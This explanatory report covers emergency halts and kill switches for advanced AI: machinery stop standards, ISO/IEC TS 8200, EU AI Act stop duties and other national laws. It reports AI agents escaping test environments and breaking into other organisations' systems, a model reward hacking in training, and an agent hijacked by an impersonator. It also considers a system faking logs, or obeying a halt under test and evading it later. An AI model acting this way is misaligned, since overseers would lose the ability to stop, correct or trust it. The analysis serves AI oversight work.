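# Mandatory human intervention and emergency halts for superintelligent AI: standards, laws and proposals

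## What a halting requirement is and what it has to settle

A halting requirement is a rule that someone must be able to stop an AI system, or must stop it when certain things happen. Governments, standards bodies, AI companies and researchers have proposed such rules for advanced AI. They often pair them with intervention points, which are defined moments or conditions at which a person must be able to review, change or stop what a system or its developer is doing. An emergency halt is a rapid stop to a running system or its training because someone suspects or sees serious harm. The popular name for the means of doing this is a "kill switch".

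Much of the recent debate concerns superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Legislators and engineers wrote most existing rules for much weaker systems, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no adopted international standard that sets a halting duty specifically for superintelligent AI. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the law professor Oren Perez, reviews forty AI governance instruments. Only one has superintelligence in its title, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, and it contains no stop provision. Perez does not present the survey as exhaustive, and it omits at least one relevant document, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 on the controllability of AI systems, which is not specific to superintelligence either. OpenAI still describes such standards as something to build. Its *Building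 standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) calls for shared international standards, and its *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) offers a "starting point" for them.

### From a training run to an agent

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one begins with pre-training, in which a developer feeds a neural network enormous amounts of data. Whenever the network gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for governments. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses, with less computing and a good deal of human labour.

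Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, which is called inference. Some developers keep the weights private and let customers send requests to servers the company controls, while others publish them. Published weights have "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, since people can copy them and pass them on indefinitely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag between the best closed models and advanced downloadable ones at only several months. So even if a company can switch off a dangerous capability today, people around the world may soon have a comparable one on their own hardware.

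A model by itself only produces output. An agent is a model joined to a program that turns this output into actions over many steps, using tools, accounts and other software. If a user asks an agent to send an email, the model outputs a request and the program sends the email, using credentials (passwords and digital keys) to access the account. Perez concludes that because the program is conventional software, revoking a credential or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever the model produces. But this depends on the owner keeping control of the program and its surroundings. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of the environment meant to contain them.

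"Stopping the AI" can mean several things. Stopping training leaves the weights at their last saved version and does not affect models already in use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did something close to this in February 2026, when it rolled back training of its Mythos Preview model after finding reward hacking (a model collecting its training reward by a shortcut). Stopping inference ends the model's output on particular servers, but the weights remain on disk and any copy elsewhere keeps running. Withdrawing a product cuts off customers, but the developer may keep using the model internally.

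Stopping an agent's actions means halting its program and revoking its permissions, while the same model keeps answering everyone else. This is harder than pressing a stop button. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in six widely used agent frameworks, actions could still take effect after a pause, cancellation or timeout. Nobody can recall a delivered email or a captured payment.

### Who has to obey

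A technical standard, published by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes how to build or manage something. Standards are not binding by themselves. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, includes guidance on planning a rollback and turning features off, but a company may ignore it. A standard gains force when a regulator adopts it or a contract or statute incorporates it. In China, generative AI providers are assessed against a technical committee's document when they file their services with the state, which gives the document more force than its formal status suggests.

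A law binds the people and firms it covers within its jurisdiction, and a court or agency can penalise those that break it. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, the European Commission can require a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model and can fine the provider if it refuses.

Treaties bind states, and they apply to companies only through the national laws that states pass to implement them. No police force can make states comply, so a treaty on halting AI would depend heavily on verification, the methods parties use to check each other's compliance. Perez found no binding stop requirement in an existing AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024.

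A voluntary commitment binds whoever makes it, through reputation and sometimes contract. President Trump described the White House Accord, which he and executives of six AI and chip companies signed, as "morally binding". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is one mixed case, because companies sign it by choice but signing is also a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Perez counts binding provisions on stopping in only seven of the forty instruments.

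### Four questions and a fifth

Perez mainly argues that the phrase "kill switch" draws attention to a device, when most of the difficulty is in the arrangements around it. Any such arrangement has to specify what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence suffices, and whose knowledge counts. Perez calls these technical affordances, interruption authority, epistemic triggers and epistemic standing.

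All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. The steps can stop at once, usually without hurting anyone. Any passer-by may press the button, the evidence is a person visibly in trouble, and no expertise is needed. Even so, people may fail to stop it. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed the marked button for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

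For AI, the question of *what can be interrupted* includes what harm the stop itself might do. An operator who abruptly shuts down a chemical plant can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore aim for a safe state, in which the stopped system causes no further harm, including through the stop itself. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computation and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and their capacity takes days to return.

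The halting authority, the person or body entitled to order a halt, may have no means of carrying it out. Whoever first notices the danger may have neither the right nor the means to halt the system, and the firm that controls the switch earns money while the system runs. Michael Vermeer, a RAND Corporation scientist interviewed in September 2026 for Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, thought the incentives discouraged using a kill switch even where building one was trivial. A system that obeys any stop command creates the opposite danger, because an impostor can give the command. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

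A halting requirement has to settle *what evidence suffices* as a trigger, meaning the event or finding that permits or requires a halt. An agent can drift from its assigned task through steps that each look sensible, so no single step would justify stopping it. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Hall that people may also have to decide before the facts are known. Requiring certainty will probably delay the halt, while accepting weaker evidence will sometimes stop a harmless system and cause real losses.

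A halting requirement also has to settle *whose knowledge counts*. Banks and hospitals that use an AI system tend to encounter its failures before the developer does, but they cannot inspect the model. The developer can, but it also designs the tests, interprets the results and has a financial interest in continuing. Airlines are better placed to question an aircraft manufacturer because they have their own engineers and flight data, and there is also an independent investigator.

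A fifth question is when operation may resume and who decides. Perez treats this as a gap in the existing rules, none of which settles who may authorise a restart or on what evidence. Without rules for ending a halt, officials may hesitate to order one, and a company under commercial pressure may lift one too early. Perez proposes that each emergency order include reasons, lapse after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary, and specify the conditions for restarting and who certifies that they have been met.

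An agent may store memories, summaries and half-finished plans. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites studies in which corrupted memory kept its influence and took effect only later. Restarting such an agent from its saved state could bring the problem back.

### Six places to stop one agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and someone feeds it forged invoices. By the time an accountant notices, the agent has paid thirty of them, emailed genuine suppliers to confirm false changes to bank details, and scheduled another transfer for that evening. Perez distinguishes six places where someone could halt a running agent, most of them controlled by different parties.

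The first is the model. Its provider can stop it from generating output, and the agent then plans no new payments. But the program that carries out the model's instructions may still execute those already issued.

The company controls the second site, the interfaces through which the agent reaches its tools. It can revoke the agent's access to the bank account, but the agent may then retry, pick another tool or find another route, such as an unblocked company card. If the agent has handed work to sub-agents, their access must be revoked too. In the design proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revoking one credential also cancels every credential derived from it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that ending an agent's session is weaker than removing its identity, because an identity that remains can keep its old trust relationships and be used to regain access.

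The third site is the server running the program. The company or its cloud operator can shut it down, which is a firmer measure and stops the forged-invoice run. But the model remains available to every other customer, and anyone with a copy of the program can start it again on another machine.

At the fourth site, the model's own servers, the provider can stop the model from answering requests. The program keeps running but gets no replies, and any outstanding tool calls can still complete. If its owner built it to fall back on a second model from another company, it may pause only briefly.

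The fifth site is the chips in those servers. Anyone who could block their use could stop the model on that hardware, whatever the software did. But export controls, the main existing means of controlling chips, govern who may acquire them, not what happens once they are running. Stopping the chips would also not directly affect the payment program, which ordinarily runs on a different firm's server.

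The remaining option is to cut the power. Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff is "technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. Even a local cutoff can corrupt the logs, and without them the company may be unable to work out which invoices were forged and which suppliers received a false email. The bank's computers are on another supply, so they still make the evening transfer on time. Only people at the bank, which is outside all six sites, can still prevent it.

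Perez does not claim that the list is complete. The agents that escaped OpenAI's test in July, for example, had been communicating through a shared store of software components, which was a seventh place to intervene. The right shutdown order depends on the case and need not follow the numbering. For the forged invoices, it would probably be to call the bank, then revoke the credentials, then stop the program, leaving the power on. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends isolating a compromised agent and recording what it touched before deleting anything, so that the repair does not destroy the evidence.

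### What no halt can undo

A halt at any site cannot undo the thirty payments or the emails. Reversing them takes further actions, which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats as part of rollback. The system returns to an earlier saved state and then performs a compensating action, where one exists, for each thing already done. The company can ask the bank to recover the money and can write to the suppliers again, but the suppliers will still have read the first email, and one may already have acted on it.

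Few published agent designs spell this out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents and other artifacts describing agents and found recovery or rollback clearly present in 2 and partly present in 38. The study does not offer these counts as an estimate of how common such controls are, because a system may have safeguards that its public description omits. A halted agent can also leave behind effects that are harder to see than a missing payment. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that a system still influences behaviour and decisions after it is withdrawn. In the example, staff might rely for months on supplier records that the agent had altered.

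If a halt cannot undo completed actions, one response is to delay their completion. Perez proposes that the law require an interval between the instruction and its irreversible effect for certain actions. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settlement, a deleted file would stay recoverable, and a message would wait for release. People could intervene during this interval without having to find the agent's servers. The delay would also slow every legitimate payment, so Perez would limit it to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where delay would be dangerous.

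## Emergency stops in technical standards: from machinery to ISO/IEC TS 8200

Rules for stopping machines are much older than rules for stopping AI, and AI standards take some of their terms from the machinery rules. The basic machinery standard is ISO 13850, *Emergency stop function* (2015), which ISO is reviewing. It covers most machinery, except hand-held or hand-operated machines and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

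*Emergency stop function* requires that a person be able to trigger the stop with a single action, usually by hitting a red button. The stop must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, but it must not disable other protections, such as the means of freeing a trapped person. It stays in effect until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine, which takes a separate action. Each button stops a particular section, machine or group of machines, called its span of control, and workers must be able to see at the button what that span is.

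IEC 60204-1, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. If a robot arm is swinging a steel plate held by an electromagnet, the brakes clamp the arm's joints, but the plate flies off if the magnet shares the circuit. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the arm to rest before the power goes off. This is slightly slower but gentler, though the designer still has to give the magnet its own supply. A category 2 stop also brings the arm to rest under control but leaves the power on, so that the arm can hold its position and resume later. This suits an ordinary pause, but an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1 because a machine that still has power can still move.

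None of this ensures that anyone presses the button. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons, because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. After the death described earlier, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents do not prove that the campaign worked.

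### When the stop is the hazard

The quickest way to stop a chemical plant may be the most dangerous. In some reactors, the reaction gives off heat and pumps circulate coolant to carry it away. If someone cuts all the power, the pumps stop while the reaction continues. The temperature rises, the reaction speeds up, and pressure builds until the vessel vents or bursts. The operators first have to stop feeding in new material, then keep the coolant moving, let the pressure down, and only then switch off the power.

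Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. Plant engineers design the sequence in advance and build much of it into a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves that takes the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. They commonly design the system so that losing power or signal also moves the plant towards that state. In the reactor, for example, a spring could close the feed valve when the current fails. American law leaves emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California also required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge order one.

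A 2013 railway accident in Quebec is a clear case of a stop causing a disaster. On the evening of 5 July, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running, the air leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Perez notes that regulators afterwards concentrated on how crews must secure a stopped train.

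### What TS 8200 contains

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), applies most of these ideas to AI. The 34-page document covers any organisation that develops or uses AI. ISO publishes a technical specification (TS) when a subject is still developing or when members cannot yet agree on a full international standard. Like other standards, TS 8200 is not binding by itself, and its introduction describes it as primarily guidance.

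The wording on intervention points is also mild. In the published version, designers "can" consider where those points should be, whereas an early rationale for the project, on the AI Standards Hub, refers to the exact points at which a transfer of control "has to be enabled".

ISO/IEC defines controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of an AI system. The system has to reveal its state well enough for the controller to control it, and it has to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. The controller can be an authorised human "or another external agent", which could be software. A company could therefore satisfy both conditions without any human intervention.

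**State observability.** A state is a stage of operation. A model's internal numbers vary continuously, so designers have to divide its behaviour into a workable list of states. Each state should be meaningful for the system's task, last long enough for people to test it, and appear in logs or similar records. For the invoice-paying agent in the previous section, the states might include drafting a payment, waiting for approval, sending the payment, and being halted.

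TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. It classes any other state as unsafe, along with any uncertain state. A system can fail without becoming unsafe, as in ISO/IEC's example of one that wrongly blocks a loan. An agent that promptly pays forged invoices is unsafe, even though it may be operating just as its designers specified. The definition is useful, especially because the EU's AI Act requires certain systems to halt in a "safe state" without defining the term, but it leaves open whose view of "unwanted" should count.

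**State transitions.** Designers should identify in advance the states people may need to move the system into, and test whether it reaches them. A controller's instruction, an outside event or the system's own rules can trigger a transition. The system may then need time to adjust as its surroundings react, as a car's stability controls do after it speeds up. If the transition fails, the system can return to its original state and either try again or stay there. This is sensible for routine changes, but in an emergency the original state is the one in which the system was doing harm, so a failed halt needs a backup outside the system. ISO/IEC also warns that some side effects are irreversible.

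**Control transfer** is the handover of control points, which are the functions, switches or signal receivers through which a controller can act on the system. As in ISO 13850, a span of control is the set of control points that serves a particular purpose. The handover does not itself stop the system. In the invoice case, the accountant would take over payment approvals and the connection to the bank, but would still have to cancel the evening transfer.

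ISO/IEC counts the time, energy and other resources used in the handover as costs, along with any effects on the surroundings. Its stated ideal is a transfer within "reasonable" limits that interrupts both sides as little as possible. A rushed transfer might leave the accountant with no record of what is pending, while a careful one lets more payments through.

**Uncertainty during transfer.** When control is transferred, the accountant may not know which payments are already on their way, and the agent may keep sending instructions because it has not registered the handover. Designers should remove or reduce such uncertainty, for example by having the new controller confirm the transfer. They can also make each payment an atomic operation, which the system guarantees to perform completely or not at all, so that no payment is half finished when control is transferred.

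For verification, ISO/IEC TS 8200 provides for functional and non-functional tests of controllability. A functional test might check that a halt command produces the halted state, and a non-functional test might measure how long that takes when the system is busy. The document also provides for validation, which checks whether the controls suit their actual use. This includes retrospective validation, which in other industries means checking a system already in service against its operating record. Annexes give examples of how to document the results. These checks improve on simply declaring that a system has a stop button, but testers can only try the states and conditions they have thought of.

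### Rollback, oversight and failing safely

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so an auditor using it examines how an organisation runs its AI work, whereas TS 8200 concerns the system itself. Perez notes that the rollback guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to a documented plan for managing failures. A company with such a plan knows which earlier version it would return to, but it may still be unable to halt an agent in the middle of a task or deal with what the agent has already sent out. ISO/IEC 42001 also became a European standard in 2026, as *Artificial intelligence* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN).

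Guidance on the people who intervene is still in draft. ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends TS 8200 and covers how people control and monitor AI systems. ISO/IEC began the project in August 2023. National bodies received the draft for a vote in November 2025, and the German comment period closed in February 2026. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published edition, and any edition will only provide guidance.

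A European draft standard on human oversight, EN 18229-3, may have more force because it contains requirements as well as guidance for organisations putting AI systems on the market. It is part of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and BSI, the British standards body, issued it for comment in July 2026 (BSI 2026).

IEEE, an international association of engineers, has a standard numbered 7009, the *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. It aims to provide ways to measure, test and certify how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong, with instructions for improving a poor result. IEEE (2024) approved it in May 2024 and published it that July, seven years after authorising the project. *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*, by Ken Wallace, who chairs the working group, describes a framework built on requirements, which anyone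 can read for free.

The part of the IEEE series closest to an emergency halt, P7009.1, is unfinished. IEEE authorised this extension, on interventions when a system behaves anomalously, in November 2024. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a paper from June 2026, still lists it as forthcoming.

### What a slow halt costs

An example with hypothetical figures shows why the time a halt takes matters. A company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each taking one action a second, and all of them start doing something harmful at once. Detection takes 60 seconds, the decision to halt takes 300, and carrying it out takes 30.

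1,000 copies × 1 action per second × (60 + 300 + 30) seconds = 390,000 actions

The agents take 300,000 of those actions while people decide whether to halt them. An instant switch would prevent only 30,000, while halving the decision time would prevent 150,000. With these numbers, settling beforehand who may order a halt and on what evidence is worth more than building a faster switch. The answer would be different if, for example, nobody noticed the problem for a day, because the delay in detection would then account for nearly all the harm.

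The same calculation gives a minimum for the holding period that Perez proposes for irreversible actions. A payment made in the first second would have to be held for about six and a half minutes for the halt to stop it. With a shorter hold, the halt would still stop the later payments.

The calculation also assumes that the number of agents stays fixed. If they could start new copies and their number doubled every 130 seconds, there would be 8,000 by the time of the halt, and together they would have taken about 1.3 million actions.

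Automatic monitoring could shorten the delay. Perez cites *SafetyDrift*, a 2026 study in which a simple monitor flagged 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At one step a second, that is less than four seconds' warning, which is too short for a manager to act on but long enough for an automatic halt. Such a halt would sometimes stop agents that were doing nothing wrong.

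### Where the assumptions give way

Emergency stops in factories work partly because engineers know what states the machine can be in. ISO/IEC accepts that engineers cannot fully know this for deep learning. Nobody can determine everything a model might output, so "unidentified states can always exist". Engineers can partly work around this by defining states for the conventional software surrounding the model, such as whether a credential is valid or a server is running. They can do this however intelligent the model is. But they cannot tell from these states what an agent has set in motion elsewhere, or whether stopping it now would leave people safe.

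TS 8200 relies on the controller seeing the system's true state, but a superintelligent system with access to its own logs might alter them. Controllers can also misinterpret accurate readings. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, alarms correctly showed high pressure, but the operators attributed it to a familiar drainage problem. The release of toxic gas killed four workers.

Relying on a competent person is another weak point. In ISO 26262, a safety standard used by car makers, "controllability" means the chance that a driver can act in time to avoid harm. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that this measure cannot apply directly to a car without a driver, and proposes rating the car's own ability to handle the hazard. This may be reasonable for a car, which its makers can test against known hazards, but for a superintelligent system it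 would mean relying on the system's own judgement when people had begun to doubt it.

People might still be able to stop such a system without being able to take over its work. If it ran an electricity grid by methods that no engineer understood, handing the controls to an engineer would achieve little. The grid would need a simpler mode that staff could run themselves and practised regularly. Even trained people may fail to act. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon all of them. TS 8200 allows a software controller, which would not have this problem, but somebody would have to establish that it was reliable.

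The assumption that a machine will not resist being stopped is the hardest to replace. Momentum can keep a robot arm moving after its brakes are applied, but the arm cannot plan to avoid them. In TS 8200, a system is "out of control" when it cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. The open-ended list of causes includes broken communications, limited resources and security problems, but it fits poorly with a system that receives a command, could obey it, and works around it instead. Such a system would fail ISO/IEC's condition that it accept instructions, so an engineer would know that it was not controllable but not how to stop it.

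Human attackers have already targeted a plant's safety shutdown system. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. The attackers had built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Perez concludes that a halt must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. TS 8200 offers a starting point, since it treats the AI and the means of controlling it as two separate systems. Testing can show that the separation held during the test, but a system that recognised the test could obey the halt then and evade it later.

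## The stop duty in the EU AI Act, compared with other law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these engineering ideas into legal duties. It has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. A system is a product with a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no single use. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which must have a stop button. Some of these systems are regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, or safety parts of them. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in an annex, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. The rules for general-purpose models let the European Commission take a model off the market.

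The Act also divides duties between the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer.

### The stop button and the duty to suspend

Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that its overseers can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must also have lesser options, such as disregarding or reversing a single output.

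Before selling the system, the provider has to assess these oversight measures in its technical file and explain them in the instructions for use. One recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, touches on the problem of a system that resists oversight, calling for built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The Act does not explain how a provider would show that its constraints meet this standard.

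After the sale, Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system using the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its own use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority "without undue delay". A bank that suspected its credit-scoring system posed such a risk would have to stop using it, but other banks could keep using the same system until the provider or a regulator acted. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

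### What national authorities can order

Articles 79 to 83 give powers to market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products on sale. Under Article 79, if a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, the authority orders the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not comply, the authority must itself restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system on its national market. If the EU then finds the national measure justified, every other member state must take restrictive measures too.

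If a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, Article 82 says the authority must require the operator to remove the danger. Article 83 lets the authority restrict or recall a high-risk system if formal failings, such as missing technical documentation, persist.

These powers mostly concern whether a product may be sold, but they can also apply to a running system because the Act defines a recall to include "disabling the use" of it. They are slow for an emergency. The 1,000 agents in the previous section's example would take about 1.8 billion actions in three weeks (15 working days). An authority can set a much shorter deadline, and the deployer should already have suspended use, but the Act does not provide for an order that takes effect within minutes.

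### The Commission's power over models

For general-purpose models, the European Commission holds this power and acts through its AI Office. Article 93(1)(c) lets it "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Perez reads this as a binding order despite the wording, because a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

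The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission does not appear to have ordered one so far.

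The AI Office has limited means of working out when it should act. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but it depends heavily on what providers disclose. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

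### What applies now

The stop button is not yet a legal requirement. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 14, 20 and 26, because the supporting standards and many of the national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Who may stop what | Trigger | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
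| Article 14(4)(e) | The deployer's overseers may halt a high-risk system | The overseers' judgement | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer must suspend its own use of a high-risk system | Reason to consider that use as instructed may present a risk | The same dates |
| Articles 79 to 83 | National authorities may order the correction, withdrawal or recall of a system | A finding of risk or formal failings | Since 2 August 2026, though most of the high-risk rules they would enforce do not yet apply |
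| Article 93(1)(c) | The Commission may have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The Commission considers it necessary | Since 2 August 2026 |

Providers of older general-purpose models get extra time to comply, generally until 2 August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Older high-risk systems may be exempt from the stop-button duty. The Act will cover a system on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model. In 2031 a private bank could therefore buy a new copy of a credit-scoring system with no stop button, as long as the first copy was on sale before 2 December 2027 and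 the design had not changed significantly. The exemption helps companies less if their systems change often, as most systems built on frontier models do.

National enforcement is also behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

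The amendment did strengthen enforcement in one respect. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. It has the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems and can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make an operator obey. For the company with a €20 billion turnover, that would be about €2.7 million a day, so it could disobey for roughly seven months before the daily penalties exceeded €600 million. Critical infrastructure is among the exceptions, so a national regulator would be responsible if a company's own agent were running a power grid.

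### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the voluntary code mentioned in the first section.

Appendix 1.4 of the Code names loss of control as a systemic risk that signatories must assess, and defines it as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having goals modified as possible sources. The Code therefore addresses a model that might work against the people trying to stop it, which most of the law in this area does not. Refusing to sign the Code does not remove the duty to address this risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes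 loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models have to address under the Act.

Measure 4.2 requires a signatory that cannot determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable to keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary". The signatory makes the determination itself.

Withdrawing the model would work best while the developer can still shut it down. If the model has already copied itself to other servers, those copies would keep running after the withdrawal. The Code's definition of loss of control includes the inability to shut down a model, but Measure 4.2 does not separately require developers to keep a working means of shutdown.

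The Code also has limited legal force. According to the 2026 amendment, following such a code does not create a presumption that a provider has complied with the Act. However, the Commission must take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### What would reach a superintelligent model

The stop-button duty depends on a system's intended use, not its capability. The invoice-paying agent from the first section would probably fall outside the duty, even if the model inside it were superintelligent, because paying suppliers is not one of the listed high-risk uses. If the same company also used that model to screen job applicants, only the screening system would need a stop button.

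The Act would be more likely to cover a superintelligent system that ran an electricity grid. In critical infrastructure, it covers "safety components". The 2026 amendment narrowed this term, and its recitals exclude systems intended only for efficiency or automation. But the definition still includes components whose failure would endanger people or property, and the failure of a grid controller presumably would.

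Article 93(1)(c) would apply to the superintelligent model itself if the provider had placed it on the EU market. Perez found no other binding stop provision in the forty instruments that applies to a general-purpose model. A recall could end European customers' access to a model that its developer hosts, but it would not necessarily affect published weights, the developer's internal use or sales elsewhere.

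The research exemption may leave a larger gap. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and several of this year's most serious incidents happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers think the exemption excludes such tests from the Act. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reported that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend.

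The Commission seems to take a broader view. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, because the Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The Office's questions cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. But asking about a test is a much smaller step than ordering a company to stop one, and no court appears to have decided whether the Commission could order that. This matters especially for superintelligent AI, since a developer will run such a model internally before selling it.

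### Seven instruments out of forty

Seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey have a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law is a marginal case. It requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer that has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

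The proportion depends partly on how Perez counts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem and contain no stop requirement. If they counted as one entry, the result would be seven out of 28. Perez also leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI. In Texas, for instance, officials can suspend the authorisation of an unsafe self-driving vehicle. Regulators may therefore have more power over particular machines than the survey implies, but these laws add little for general-purpose AI.

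Of the seven laws, only the EU's, Korea's and Vietnam's provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others suspend a service, cut off a flow of information, or end someone's right to use the system. The American bills in the next section would go further, and the company frameworks discussed later are voluntary.

Since 2020, Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has let the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The developer, provider or user who receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. This gives public officials a power over running systems that the EU Act lacks, and they can use it without first showing that anyone has broken a rule.

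The weakness is that the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt the shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to activate something it never built. Perez also doubts that a power spread across all of central government, with no agency in charge, would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation. That law mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research on how to implement it.

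**Vietnam.** Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national law on who is responsible for stopping AI. Under Article 12, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require suspension or recall without waiting for the company to fail to act. But the companies' duty and the agencies' power both apply only after a serious incident.

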